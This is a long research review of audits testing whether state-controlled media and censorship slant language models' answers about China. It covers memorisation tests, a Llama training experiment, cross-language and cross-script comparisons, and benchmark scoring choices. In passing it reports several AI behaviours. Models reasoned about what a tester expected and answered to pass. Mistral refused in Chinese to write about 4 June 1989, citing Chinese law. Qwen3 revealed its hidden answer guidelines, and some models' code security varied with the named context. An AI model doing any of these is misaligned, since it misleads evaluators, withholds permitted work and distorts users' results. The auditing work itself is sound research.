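The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and they completed the ordinary web phrases at the same rate or a lower one. These rates are low, but models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for one 6-billion-parameter model.

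The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary phrases, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers, so guessing does not explain the result. The researchers looked up how the first half of each phrase continued elsewhere on the Chinese web. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with about 6% of the state phrases.

Many of the state phrases were slogans that appear on very many pages, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Confidences". A model that completes one was trained on text containing the slogan, but not necessarily on a scripted article. The researchers also got models to reproduce text from randomly chosen paragraphs of widely reprinted scripted articles, which is better evidence that the models were trained on the articles themselves. A model can reproduce a slogan without its answers favouring the government.

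### Training a model on state news

The third study tested whether reading state text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
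- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers then gave each version, and a copy of Llama 2 without the extra documents, the same post-training, almost all of it in English. They asked every version, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the version with extra training or the original gave the answer more favourable to China.

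After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model won nearly 80% of the comparisons. It would have won about half if the extra documents had made no difference. Other state news and general web pages also made answers more favourable, but other state news had a smaller effect and general web pages had the smallest.

The 80% is the share of comparisons won, so a slightly more favorable answer counts as much as a complete reversal. Some of the changes were large. The original model answered that China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on general web pages still called China autocratic, but it answered that local elections are fair and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party.

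This experiment is the only one of the six studies that shows training text causing a slant. The versions differed only in the documents they were trained on, so those documents must have caused the differences in their answers. Comparing the three sets also shows that extra Chinese text alone does not explain the effect. It is less certain that scripting itself caused the difference between the two kinds of news, because the topics were as broad as "local politics" and the scripted articles may have been about national leaders more often.

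The effect could be much larger or smaller in commercial models. The researchers point out that text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the state news came last. It also came in one concentrated block, whereas a company would mix it with many other kinds of text. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so companies that post-train their models in Chinese might weaken it without trying to.

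Llama 2's age is a lesser problem, because the experiment gave similar results with Llama 3.1, from 2024. The published margins of error reflect differences between questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the added documents. It also appeared in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean and English. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they too should answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English.

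### The same question in Chinese and English

To test this prediction, Waight and colleagues asked a model each question once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each answer into the other language, so a rater could read both answers in Chinese or both in English without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. The rater then chose the answer that reflected more positively on the country, leader or institution the question was about.

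Nine research assistants rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in this way. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries.

In the researchers' supplement, the results for those other questions tended to fall into two groups, with most raters preferring the Chinese answer on some questions and the English answer on others. These preferences largely cancelled out in the 52.8% average. The control therefore shows that GPT-3.5 was not more positive about every country in Chinese, but language still affected its answers about some of them.

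The researchers then used models as judges to test more questions and models. The judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For several of the models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear preference on the United States or Britain. Each judge came from the same company as the models it judged, which could have biased the results. Correcting the results with human ratings changed them little.

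The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models answered more favourably in Chinese. But in a sample of 98 Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics, only about 30% asked for information or an opinion, while about half began with a request to write something, such as a school essay or a work document.

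### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the press causes the difference between languages, the same pattern should appear in other countries with a controlled press, most clearly where one country produces most of the text in a language. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden. They asked four models 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

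The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the one in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so.

This is a correlation across countries that differ in much more than press freedom. Several countries with the least press freedom, such as Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, also have languages with relatively little text online. A model trained on little Tajik text might write blander and more positive answers in Tajik. To check for this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern generally disappeared, so a tendency to write positively in certain languages does not explain it. However, answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China.

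The results also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and mostly held with Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, stresses that the results are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please governments or that governments controlled the press with chatbots in mind.

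### Other explanations for the language gap

A model might adapt its answers to its likely reader. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese is likely to come from mainland China, and post-training often rewards answers that users like. The Llama experiment shows that training text alone can produce a gap between languages, but not that it causes the gap in commercial models. The warmer answers about North Korea count somewhat against the idea that models adapt to the reader, because praise for another country's government would do less to please Chinese readers.

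The same researchers ran a smaller test on vaccination, and its results are equally ambiguous. They asked models in many languages at what age a child should receive a given vaccine. The more a language's speakers were concentrated in one country, the more likely the model was to give that country's official schedule. Waight and colleagues treat this as a sign that other public institutions can influence models through training text. But a helpful model would also give the Vietnamese schedule to a parent writing in Vietnamese if it inferred from the language that the parent lived in Vietnam. A direct test would keep the question in Chinese and vary only whether the user claims to live in Beijing, Taipei or Toronto.

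Translation could also change an answer's tone. If it made answers sound warmer, it would favor the Chinese answer when raters read the pair in English and the English answer when they read it in Chinese. The model judges saw every pair in both languages, so most of this effect should cancel out. The questions themselves may also differ in tone between the languages, as Pan and Xu's did. But the researchers used the same templates for other countries, so a difference in wording alone should have affected answers about Britain too.

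It is also possible that Chinese writers are more positive about China than English-speaking writers, whatever the state does. The general web pages in the Llama experiment made answers more favourable even after the researchers removed text that resembled state media. This could be because of ordinary patriotism or because censors had deleted criticism. The experiment cannot separate the two, because nobody has an uncensored version of the mainland Chinese web for comparison.

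### Repeating the studies on current models

The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies had essentially retired the models they tested by the time their paper came out. They therefore repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the cross-national study on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The *Model Audit* section of their website reports that every commercial model they tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

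The cross-national pattern also remained. Messing, another of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers were in the national language, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Unlike in the original study, the researchers excluded refusals. *Cross-National Audit* gives a refusal rate of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the DeepSeek results leave out many of the questions.

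Messing also reports that newer models memorise state phrases at much higher rates. An increase is plausible, since larger models generally memorise more, but the two sets of results are not fully comparable. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new models could write up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 64 for the old ones. The program now searched the whole continuation for the best match, so longer text gave it more chances to find one. Only the new models were instructed to continue the text without comment.

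*Cross-Model Audit* explains that a model that strongly favours China in both English and Chinese will have only a small gap between the two languages, and might look more neutral than a model that favours China only in Chinese. The researchers therefore also compared different models' answers in the same language. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Text on the open web does not easily explain why a Chinese model favours China more than American models do, because American developers can use that text too. Similarly, training data could not account for the whole gap in refusals that Pan and Xu found.

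The researchers have not repeated the Llama experiment on a 2026 model, so the direct evidence that state text causes the slant still comes from two small, older models. The evidence from current models is indirect.

### Comparing simplified and traditional Chinese

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compares the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland with the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This avoids most of the differences in grammar, vocabulary and word associations that come with comparing English and Chinese. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters differently, so a model can distinguish the two versions.

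Each question was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The 1,147 sensitive subjects included keywords that Chinese platforms censor, political prisoners, and religious and political topics. The control subjects were 491 ordinary nouns. The researchers asked seven American models every question ten times in simplified Chinese characters and ten times in traditional ones. In one example, ChatGPT's simplified-character answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, while its traditional-character answer described mass detention and accused the government of genocide.

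To measure such differences at scale, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text written under censorship. Their censored examples were 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, a mainland Chinese online encyclopedia, and their uncensored examples came from Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier was 99.98% accurate on other articles from the same two sites. It was 91% accurate on news, which it had not seen in training, correctly labelling 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

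The researchers also counted refusals, measured how opinionated the answers were, and tested how closely the answers associated each subject with positive and negative adjectives. They repeated everything with English questions that asked for an answer in one script or the other. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference between the scripts.

| Measure | Sensitive subjects, asked in Chinese | Ordinary nouns, asked in Chinese | Sensitive subjects, asked in English | Ordinary nouns, asked in English |
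|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinionated answers | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Classified as censored | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Association with adjectives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models have a censorship bias. But they ran eight tests on each model for the sensitive subjects and counted a model as biased if even one result was significant. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would have about a one in three chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34).

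Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in 56 tests. The sensitive subjects produced 32 and the ordinary nouns produced 18, so something other than censorship must also make answers differ between the scripts. Small differences were also easier to detect for the sensitive subjects because there were more of them.

Another reason the refusals are weak evidence is that most models refused more often in traditional characters, whereas models that had absorbed Chinese censorship would naturally refuse more often in simplified ones. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction as possible bias. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in simplified. Most of this gap came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the largest category of refusals was sexual content.

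The classifier gives clearer results for some models. When asked about sensitive subjects in Chinese, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 gave answers that resembled censored text more often in simplified characters than in traditional ones, with no significant difference on the ordinary nouns. Llama 3.2 showed the same difference on sensitive subjects, but also on the nouns. For the two Claude models, the classifier labeled a substantial share of the traditional answers as censored but almost none of the simplified ones. Mainland censorship seems unlikely to affect Claude mainly in the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the classifier was probably reacting to something else, such as writing style.

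Baidu Baike and Wikipedia differ in tone, format and local vocabulary as well as in censorship. The researchers converted answers in traditional characters to simplified ones before classifying them, but this does not turn Taiwanese expressions into mainland ones. The fall in accuracy from 99.98% to 91% suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the two websites. The news test cannot show how much the classifier learned about censorship, because state media and *The New York Times* also differ in style and subject.

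Comparing scripts also cannot rule out that a model adapts its answers to the reader, since traditional characters suggest someone from Taiwan or Hong Kong. It cannot separate the effect of mainland censorship from that of Taiwanese and Hong Kong writers' own political views. It may also underestimate the influence of state text, because in the Llama experiment state news in simplified characters made answers in traditional characters more favourable too. To isolate the effect of censorship, researchers could train one copy of a model on censored articles and another on uncensored articles about the same subjects, all in simplified characters and a similar style.

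## Testing current models in ordinary tasks and on other countries

Most of the models in the experiments so far are out of date, and most of the questions were openly about Chinese politics. In a newer audit, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to current models and a few older ones (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). The main chart covers 25 models: 10 Chinese, 11 American and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. The questions were in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese, and the models wrote free-form answers.

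An answer scores +1 if it has a "pro-China lean", 0 if it is mixed and −1 if it is critical, and each model's scores are averaged. An answer has a pro-China lean if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question about what should happen.

Zero on this scale is therefore not the same as accuracy. The Chinese government says that hundreds of millions of its citizens have escaped poverty since the 1980s, and most economists agree. A model that repeats this claim could score +1 for a true statement because it agrees with an official position. The stated standpoint matters less in comparisons between models.

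The chart appears to rank the models from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, is first and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max is second, but the rankings of Chinese and non-Chinese models overlap. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is seventh, above four Chinese models, and one Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some Chinese models also criticise the Chinese government plainly. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively.

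### How refusals change the ranking

Readers of the Vals chart can choose whether a refusal scores 0, scores +1 or drops out of the average. Two invented models that each receive 100 questions show how much this choice matters:

| Model | Pro-China | Mixed | Critical | Refused | Score if refusals are 0 | Score if refusals are +1 | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
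| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Model A scores as more pro-China than the other model only if a refusal counts as +1. Scoring refusals that way counts them as helping the Chinese government, which is unfair to a model that avoids politics everywhere. Scoring a refusal as 0 equates it with a mixed answer. If refusals are left out, a model can improve its score by declining the questions on which it would otherwise repeat the official line.

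The choice probably matters most for DeepSeek. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. This fits the shift from refusal to framing that Frank, and Yang and colleagues, reported in Qwen models.

A Chinese model that readily answers questions about China may still decline to write criticism of it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often 19 models comply with writing requests involving the kinds of claims that influence campaigns spread. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about benign claims but only 18% of those about claims critical of China. Compliance fell by less than 10 points for ten of the models, but by 64 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts outright, which could account for up to 28 points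 of Kimi K3's drop, so much of the rest must have come from the model.

Refusals can also distort a comparison between languages. In Waight and colleagues' original method, the judge compared refusals with ordinary answers and usually picked the ordinary answer as more favourable to China. A model that refused in Chinese but answered in English would then look less favourable to China in Chinese, so the newer *Model Audit* leaves out any question that a model refused in either language.

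### Aleph Alpha's test of balanced answers

In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a simpler measure, the share of balanced answers. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, the company hand-picked 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Its scoring system distinguished balanced explanations from responses that repeated the Party's position, evaded the question or refused to answer.

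Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70% and Mistral Small for 92%. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers.

Aleph Alpha's measure counts a refusal as a failure, whereas the Vals scale can score it the same as a mixed answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so at most about a third of its answers could have been balanced, even if it never repeated the official line. Aleph Alpha's four categories, as Jarvis AI reports them, also don't include one for one-sided criticism of China. An answer that ignored the government's side entirely might therefore pass as balanced, though it would score −1 on the Vals scale.

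Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the results. It sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that want to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) describes a competing open-weight model that the company launched within about a week of publishing the test. This interest does not make the figures wrong, and Jarvis AI notes that the company published its method and sample answers, but the percentages depend on which questions its staff chose.

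The company also found the Party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The company attributes this to about 3,500 examples in the model's post-training data that DeepSeek and Qwen models helped generate. These were only about 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as training a copy of the model without those 3,500.

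### Deployment, answer format and agents

Most models in the Vals audit gave answers more favourable to China when questioned in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, as the work of Waight and colleagues would predict. The gaps were much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to infer what kind of answer suits the setting, so he added a system prompt stating that the model was running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or in an unspecified place.

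Some models answered more favourably to China when the company was said to be in mainland China than when it was said to be in the United States. Stating a US deployment generally reduced the lean of the Chinese models. The stated location can change while the language stays the same, so this is close to the direct test missing from the research on state media. Some models do adapt to their setting, which could explain part of the language gap, but this test doesn't show how much.

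A model that adapts to a Chinese setting may act as if Chinese law applied, as well as giving answers that please the reader. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that the French model Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute about 4 June 1989, sometimes citing Chinese law as the reason.

The models' positions also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov made them answer yes or no in a fixed format, which left no room for a mixed answer. They also showed much more awareness of being tested and reasoned about which response the examiner expected. A model that does this may choose its answer to pass the test, so its score may be a poor guide to what it would write for an ordinary user.

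When Mendès France asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, it answered "no" or otherwise denied that the camps exist 69 times out of 70. It never did so in ten answers in French and English. The gap is far too large to be chance, and the model was made by a French company. But the bare "no" answers suggest that at least some of the questions invited a one-word reply, and the model might describe the camps differently in a paragraph.

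Decision models, such as Jev, normally produce quick structured outputs for sorting and choosing between options, so a multiple-choice test resembles their ordinary use in a way that an essay question would not. Ozerov found that these models give high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

Companies also increasingly run models as agents, inside a program called a harness that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Ozerov cautiously reports that in two harnesses for coding agents, Pi and DeepSeek's own, the Chinese models typically refused less, endorsed fewer official positions and leaned less toward China. One possible cause is that a harness adds instructions about programming, which change the setting much as a stated US deployment does. Giving a model the same instructions without the tools would test this.

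Retraining seems to remove the lean only partly. Some versions of Qwen that outside developers had fine-tuned to reduce the lean scored lower than the original, but the original positions still sometimes appeared in their answers.

### Official terms in routine work

Someone who asks a model for a list of delivery destinations does not expect a political answer, and may copy the list into a website without checking whether it says "Taiwan" or "Taiwan, Province of China". Questions about politics, such as whether Taiwan is a country, do not test for this, so Vals also gave the models tasks in which politics was only incidental. Some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

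A model's use of the term "province of China" for Taiwan is weak evidence of state influence on its developer. The international standard for country codes also lists Taiwan that way, and many websites copy its wording, so the model could have learned the term from them. An auditor would need to compare how often different models use the term in the same task, and whether they still use it when the user has already written "Taiwan".

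Small slants in routine work could spread widely. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. The French state also offered two Chinese models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V4 Flash, through a platform that serves more than 70 public projects. Mendès France reports in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (2026) that the platform warned of possible censorship in its description of the DeepSeek model but not in its description of Qwen3-Coder.

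Political context may affect even work that contains no political statements. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a test by the company Hirundo in which the security of Qwen3-Coder's code varied with the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo distributes a modified version of the model, so it has an interest in the result. According to CEIAS's summary, the security firm CrowdStrike had earlier found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and that mentioning a sensitive setting such as Tibet raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. Insecure code is not political steering, because it promotes no account of events, but an audit limited to political questions would miss it.

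### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high on everyday subjects

An earlier experiment looked for official narratives in answers about everyday life. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They took 1,200 Chinese-language news stories from a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls and had a model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. Both models answered every question in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English.

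GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese propaganda, such as slogans and one-sided selection of facts. A score of 1 on any sign, defined in the instructions as slight or subtle, was enough to label the whole answer propaganda. The table gives the results for simplified Chinese in some of the 11 subject areas, as counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | Questions | R1 answers labelled propaganda | o3-mini-high answers labelled propaganda |
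|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,200 | 82 | 58 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | 21 | 15 |
| Economy and finance | 102 | 8 | 10 |
| Culture and entertainment | 162 | 12 | 8 |
| Lifestyle | 126 | 3 | 0 |
| Travel and tourism | 48 | 4 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that such bias reaches cultural and tourism content, which is plausible, and that it is markedly more common there in R1, which the numbers hardly support. On tourism, the two models had the same number of labelled answers in simplified Chinese, and o3-mini-high had one more than R1 in traditional Chinese. On culture, lifestyle and tourism together, R1 had 19 labelled answers and o3-mini-high had 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. In English, GPT-4o labelled only one of R1's 1,200 answers and two of o3-mini-high's.

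What counts as propaganda is also open to dispute. One tourism question was about how cultural events and cooperation between regions could help a local economy recover. R1's answer in simplified Chinese used only Chinese examples and didn't criticize them. Its answer in traditional Chinese used festivals in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its English answer used Austin and Liverpool. GPT-4o labelled only the simplified Chinese answer propaganda, but a reader in Shanghai might find Chinese examples more useful. To separate local relevance from propaganda, an auditor could ask the same question in Japanese or German and check whether the answers praise those countries' projects just as uncritically.

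Removing names did not always remove political content from a question. One question about education still contained phrases from Chinese official policy, such as developing students' morals, intellect, physical fitness, aesthetic sense and labour skills. In simplified Chinese, R1 added 13 more official terms in its answer, by the researchers' count, and o3-mini-high added two. Both models received the same question, so its wording cannot explain the difference, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

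The two models differed much more clearly in their treatment of the United States. GPT-4o labelled 60 of R1's simplified Chinese answers as anti-American, and none of o3-mini-high's. More than half of the 60 were about geopolitics or domestic politics, and none were about lifestyle.

One person checked a sample of 60 answers from each model for propaganda. The published agreement figures are consistent with 15 labelled answers in each sample, although the paper describes 30. This person agreed with 12 of the 15 labels for R1 and 13 of the 15 for o3-mini-high. The agreement is reasonable, but the samples are too small to show whether a difference of a few answers on tourism or culture is real.

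### Chinese positions in answers about other countries

The CEIAS experiment tested answers about countries other than China. It was inspired by an Estonian intelligence report that DeepSeek inserted Chinese propaganda into answers about Estonia's security. CEIAS asked the same 40 questions about every country, from Estonia and Kenya to Cuba and the United States, and analysed the answers about Taiwan separately. The questions covered topics from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and surveillance. Some were about a country's position on an international issue, such as the war in Ukraine.

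CEIAS found that questions about human rights prompted mentions of China whichever country they named, with no clear effect of that country's political system or its relations with Beijing. The trigger must therefore be the topic. If China had come up only in questions about its rivals, that would have pointed to the country as the trigger.

The four models were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5. Each answered every question once in English and once in Mandarin in April 2026, at temperature 0. Claude scored answers from 0 to 3, where 2 or more means that material about China displaced a substantial part of the answer. It gave 551 answers a score of 2 or more, apparently out of 5,760 in English, or about 10%. About two-thirds of the 551 were complete diversions. The table shows the rates for the ten most affected topics and for the single question "What is [country]'s policy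 regarding Taiwan?"

| Model | Ten topics, English | Ten topics, Mandarin | Taiwan policy, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14% | 14% | 86% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 24% | 59% | 71% |

The figures of 24% and 59% are for the worst topics, so they overstate how often the models do this in general. All four models gave clean answers to questions about cuisine, geography and education, and to most economic questions.

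In English, the spillover also occurs mainly in two models, Kimi and DeepSeek. If the Taiwan policy question is one of the ten topics, as its high rate implies, it accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14%. On the other nine topics, Qwen averaged about 6% and GLM about 4%, compared with 37% for Kimi and 30% for DeepSeek.

The Taiwan policy question is a poor test of spillover because it concerns China directly. Some governments, such as Pakistan's, publicly endorse Beijing's position on Taiwan, so an accurate account of their policy will sound like Chinese official rhetoric. Claude's instructions allowed relevant mentions of China, but nobody ran a blinded human check of how well it distinguished them from diversions. The questions about domestic politics are better evidence, since a model has no reason to mention China when asked, for example, how Kenya treats its opposition. Diversions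 on that topic rose from 23% in English to 65% in Mandarin.

Qwen's results show that a model can slant its answers about China without doing the same for other countries. In an investigation that CEIAS cites, China Media Project got Qwen3 to reveal guidelines for its answers. The guidelines for China included "Keep the answer positive and constructive", while those for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutrality. A model that has learned this distinction would do well in the CEIAS experiment and badly in a test about Xinjiang. But in some versions, the slant can also appear in answers about other countries. Jarvis AI reports that when Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's way of governing the internet.

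CEIAS suspects that keywords such as "human rights" and "opposition" set off the diversions. Rewording the questions to avoid those keywords would test this, for instance by asking what happens to Kenyans who campaign against their president. The experiment should also include American or European models for comparison. They probably insert Chinese slogans very rarely, but without their results we can't tell how many of the flags are the judge's mistakes. This is especially true in Mandarin, where ordinary diplomatic language may resemble official rhetoric more closely.

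Taiwan had the highest rates, with 81% of 160 answers scoring 2 or more. Qwen, which rarely diverted on other subjects, did so in 39 of 40 answers, and GLM did so in half of its answers. When asked about Taiwan's "national cuisine", Qwen began by stating that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", then discussed the food. The word "national" may have prompted the correction, since it is harmless in a question about Japan but implies here that Taiwan is a state. The separate test on Taiwan's sovereignty, in which 15 of 17 models expressed different positions in Chinese and English, cannot show whether the word mattered because its questions were openly political. Asking only what people in Taiwan like to eat would show whether mentioning Taiwan is enough to prompt the correction.

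## Where the methods disagree and how to combine them

Every audit design compares a model's answer with something else, and the choice of comparison limits what kinds of steering the audit can detect.

| Comparison | Used by | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | Noels and colleagues | A fact that one model leaves out and nearly all the others include | An omission that several models share |
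| A list of facts | Yang and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues | Missing or false statements, even if every model makes the same mistake | Slanted wording around correct facts |
| A mirrored event in another country | Frank | Special treatment of one country's events | A slant that affects both events |
| The same question in another language | Lim and Röttger, Waight and colleagues | A lean that changes with the language | A lean that is equally strong in both languages |
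| The model's own reasoning | Qiu and colleagues | A fact that the model produced and then left out | A slant in both the reasoning and the answer |
| The same model before post-training | Bladon and Bent | A lean that post-training added | A lean that the earlier version has but does not express |

A model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose it gives every required fact about the camps in Xinjiang but always begins with the government's reasons for building them. Checking its answers against a list of required facts would miss this slant, and so would comparing its answers across languages if it began the same way in each. A mirrored question about another country's camps could reveal the slant, unless the model began that answer with the government's reasons too.

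### Does origin or language matter more?

Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered much more than the language of the question. Guey and colleagues found that the two mattered about equally. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found that language explained about five times as much as the choice of model. These results are compatible because the studies used different models, issues and outcomes.

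Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models from five countries write about 14 general topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They trained a classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, topic for 26% and model for 12%.

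The 12% covers every difference between models, including differences in origin. But this measure could miss much of what the other studies were designed to detect. If a model repeated a government's account in all three kinds of passage, its neutral passages could still fall in the middle. Sixteen languages also allow more variation than the two used in most other studies.

When a study tests only a few models, the choice of models can decide the result. On Bladon and Bent's scale, where 0 is neutral and positive scores favour China, the four Chinese models scored +2.91 (Qwen), +0.17 (Baichuan), −0.10 (GLM) and −0.72 (Yi) in English. Their average is +0.57, but without Qwen it is −0.22. A study with Qwen as its only Chinese model would find a large effect of origin, and one with only Yi would find that a Chinese model disfavours China.

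The issue matters just as much. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, language had the larger effect on texts about China's technological self-reliance, while origin had the larger effect on most of the US issues. The result can also depend on which other country is in the dispute. Qwen favoured China over Japan at odds of about 80 to 1, but over Indonesia at only about 2 to 1.

Some surveys show little effect from either a model's country of origin or the language of the prompt. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral and social values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. A survey of general values would therefore be a poor way to look for Beijing's influence on answers about Tibet.

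Whether language or origin has the larger effect can depend on how the effect is measured. In Yang and colleagues' photograph study, with Claude as the judge, language had the larger effect in percentage points (10.1 against 8.9), but origin had the larger odds ratio (3.57 against 3.06). With GPT-5.5 as the judge, language had the larger effect on both measures. Reporting both effects for each issue is more useful than ranking them overall.

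### Why one judge flagged too much and others too little

Frank's judge, Gemini, labelled nearly three times as many answers politically evasive as a person did. In the photograph study, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered framed. This difference probably comes largely from the tasks rather than the models, because Claude Haiku flagged twice as many of Frank's answers as the person did.

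Frank's judges sorted each answer into one of eight categories, including evasive, partly factual and generic filler. An incomplete answer could fit any of these three, and Gemini often chose evasive where the human judge chose one of the others. Many answers were also unclear cases because most came from models that Frank had altered.

Yang and colleagues asked the judge a yes-or-no question instead. To answer yes, the judge had to identify a framing strategy, decide that it systematically favoured the official narrative and quote the words that showed it. The judge could not quote a missing fact, so the quotation requirement probably made it harder to flag answers that favoured the official narrative by omission.

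Two people largely agreed about which of Frank's answers were evasive (kappa 0.93), but the three experts in the photograph study often disagreed. Whether Claude flagged too few answers therefore depends on how the experts' votes are combined. Claude flagged about half as many answers as a majority of the experts did, but exactly as many as all three flagged, though not necessarily the same ones.

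Comparisons tend to be more stable than rates when the judge changes. Amayuelas and colleagues used three judges from different developers to assess whether models argued equally well for both sides of an issue. The share of lopsided pairs ranged from 2.8% to 14.1% depending on the judge, but with all three judges, the lopsided pairs were concentrated on the same topics and leaned in the same direction.

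### Whose account is neutral?

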